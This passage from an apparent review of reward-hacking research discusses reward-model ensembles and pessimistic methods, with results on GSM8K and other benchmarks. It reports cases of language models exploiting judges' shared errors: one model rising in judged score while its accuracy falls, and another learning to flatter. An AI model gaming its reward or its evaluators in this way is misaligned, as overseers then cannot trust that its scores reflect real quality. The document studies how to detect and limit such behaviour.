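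The cautious planner therefore shouldn't decide whether to ask. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* separates planning from the choice of questions. The robot drives cautiously and stores the environments it meets until it has a batch. The method then chooses the question it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about the true reward, whether the answer is likely to be favourable or not. Each question offers a few reward functions, and a person picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in each environment in the batch. The robot updates its posterior after each answer and carries the result into the next batch, including what it has learned about terrain that was new to it.

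Until the batch is full, the robot still drives past the gold, which the paper calls "blindness to success". The method also needs a person to judge many routes, and it interprets the answers with a model of how people choose, so the questions can reintroduce the errors that Freedman and colleagues describe.

### Mistakes that every reward model shares

Nobody can write down a list of candidate rewards for language models, so developers usually train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a measure of doubt. Hahami and colleagues showed that the common methods of combining the models' scores follow from one formula, but these methods all respond only to differences between the models.

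In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that this approach misses errors that all the reward models share. Suppose ten reward models all give a flattering response a score of 10. The response may deserve a 10, or it may deserve a 2 and all ten models overrate flattery by 8 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the scores can tell them apart. Taking the minimum or subtracting the variance leaves the response at 10. The certain loophole in the original argument escapes a penalty for the same reason, except that there the missing spread is across trajectories instead of reward models.

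The size of the blind spot depends on how much the models' errors have in common. If J models have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent models would. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models' errors are unbiased, the loss from imperfect rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of models n grows. But developers often fine-tune all the models from the same base model, and averaging can't remove the mistakes they share as a result.

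Training leads a model to exploit these shared mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while several other models judged its solutions. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell while the judges' combined score kept rising, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most judges endorsed even though the answers were wrong. Accuracy had also collapsed with a single judge.

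Afrin and Shihab also tested whether caution across judges beats a plain average. A small language model wrote up to 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems, and five judges scored them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Choosing the answer with the best average score found a correct one for 12 problems. Choosing by the lowest of the five scores found one for 13, and so did subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Five judges did slightly better than one on average, but these numbers are too small to show whether caution improves on averaging.

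The remedy is evidence from outside the group, such as exact answers or human checks. This evidence has errors too, and if it comes from a single noisy judge, that judge's errors can't be distinguished from a mistake shared by all the others. Two outside sources with unrelated errors would solve this in principle. But the two held-out judges that Afrin and Shihab compared had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended questions, so they didn't agree on what made a good answer to the open-ended questions. Even on GSM8K, where exact answers were available, 80 pairs of responses were too few for a useful guarantee. Afrin and Shihab estimate that it would take about 100,000 pairs.

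### Does pessimism make reward hacking better or worse?

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about pessimism, with one finding that it greatly reduces reward hacking and the other that it makes later reward hacking worse.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, study best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grows, so does the chance that a bad response gets a high score. They therefore subtract a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar responses. To identify these, they train a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal activity. When the prediction is poor, the response is probably unlike the typical ones, so they lower its score.

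The small network was trained only on GSM8K and tested on GSM8K and two other benchmarks. The table gives the share of correct answers when the method picks from 512 responses.

| Chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3%, then fell almost 8 points by N = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked higher and fell 1.5 points.

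The penalty uses only one reward model, so it doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models. It can catch a mistake that every reward model would share, as long as the responses that exploit the mistake look unusual. For example, it moved a wrong answer from the top of 1,000 responses to 996th, partly because the answer ignored the required format. But the penalty has no effect on a loophole made of familiar parts, like the boat going back and forth over one arrow. In this respect it works more like the list of tested terrains than like a posterior over rewards. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model altogether gave the best results, but this is stronger evidence about that reward model than about how to hedge between several.

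Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, tested a different kind of caution. They first used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a 14-billion-parameter model on pairs of better and worse responses, with three values of β, a constant that controls how close the model stays to its starting point. They then trained each version further to maximise the average score of three reward models, and tracked its true accuracy on GSM8K. To measure damage, they compared the reward models' score with the accuracy, each relative to its starting value, and added up the amounts by which the score was higher.

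| β in the first stage | Damage in the second stage | Mean disagreement among reward models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The model that had stayed closest to its starting point was damaged the most. Sahoo and colleagues argue that this happened because a more conservative model writes less varied responses, so further training quickly finds the reward models' weak spots.

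The evidence for this is thin. Three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The strength of a second-stage penalty also depended on β, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage. Variety, measured as entropy, was nearly the same for all three models (0.81 to 0.82), and the proof in the appendix implies that a larger β increases entropy, the opposite of what the explanation requires. The damage measure is also fragile. It ignores every moment when accuracy had grown more than the score, which was most of the time. For the least conservative model, the difference in growth reached about 3 million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting accuracy of almost zero.

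Even if the result holds up, it doesn't contradict Yu and colleagues, who penalised unfamiliar responses when choosing between them and never changed the language model itself. Sahoo and colleagues kept a model close to its starting point in one stage, then let it maximise an average of reward models in the next, with no penalty when the reward models disagreed. Their agent was conservative about its own behaviour but not averse to doubt about the reward. Disagreement rose along with the damage, so penalising it in the second stage might have helped, but they didn't try this.

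Pessimism during the first kind of training can also be useful by itself. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the preference data into separate parts, train one model on each with a version of DPO, and favour responses to which all the models give a reasonable probability. Response quality rose and levelled off with this method, whereas with ordinary DPO it rose for a few rounds of training and then fell. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 76.1% of comparisons with the original, against 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent the same decline. More models aren't always better, because each one then learns from less data.

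Barla and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simplified setting with finitely many prompts and responses. The guarantee assumes that the preference labels are noisy but come from the true reward. If the raters all like flattery more than the designer does, every model learns to flatter from its own part of the data, and the most pessimistic combination of the models will flatter too.
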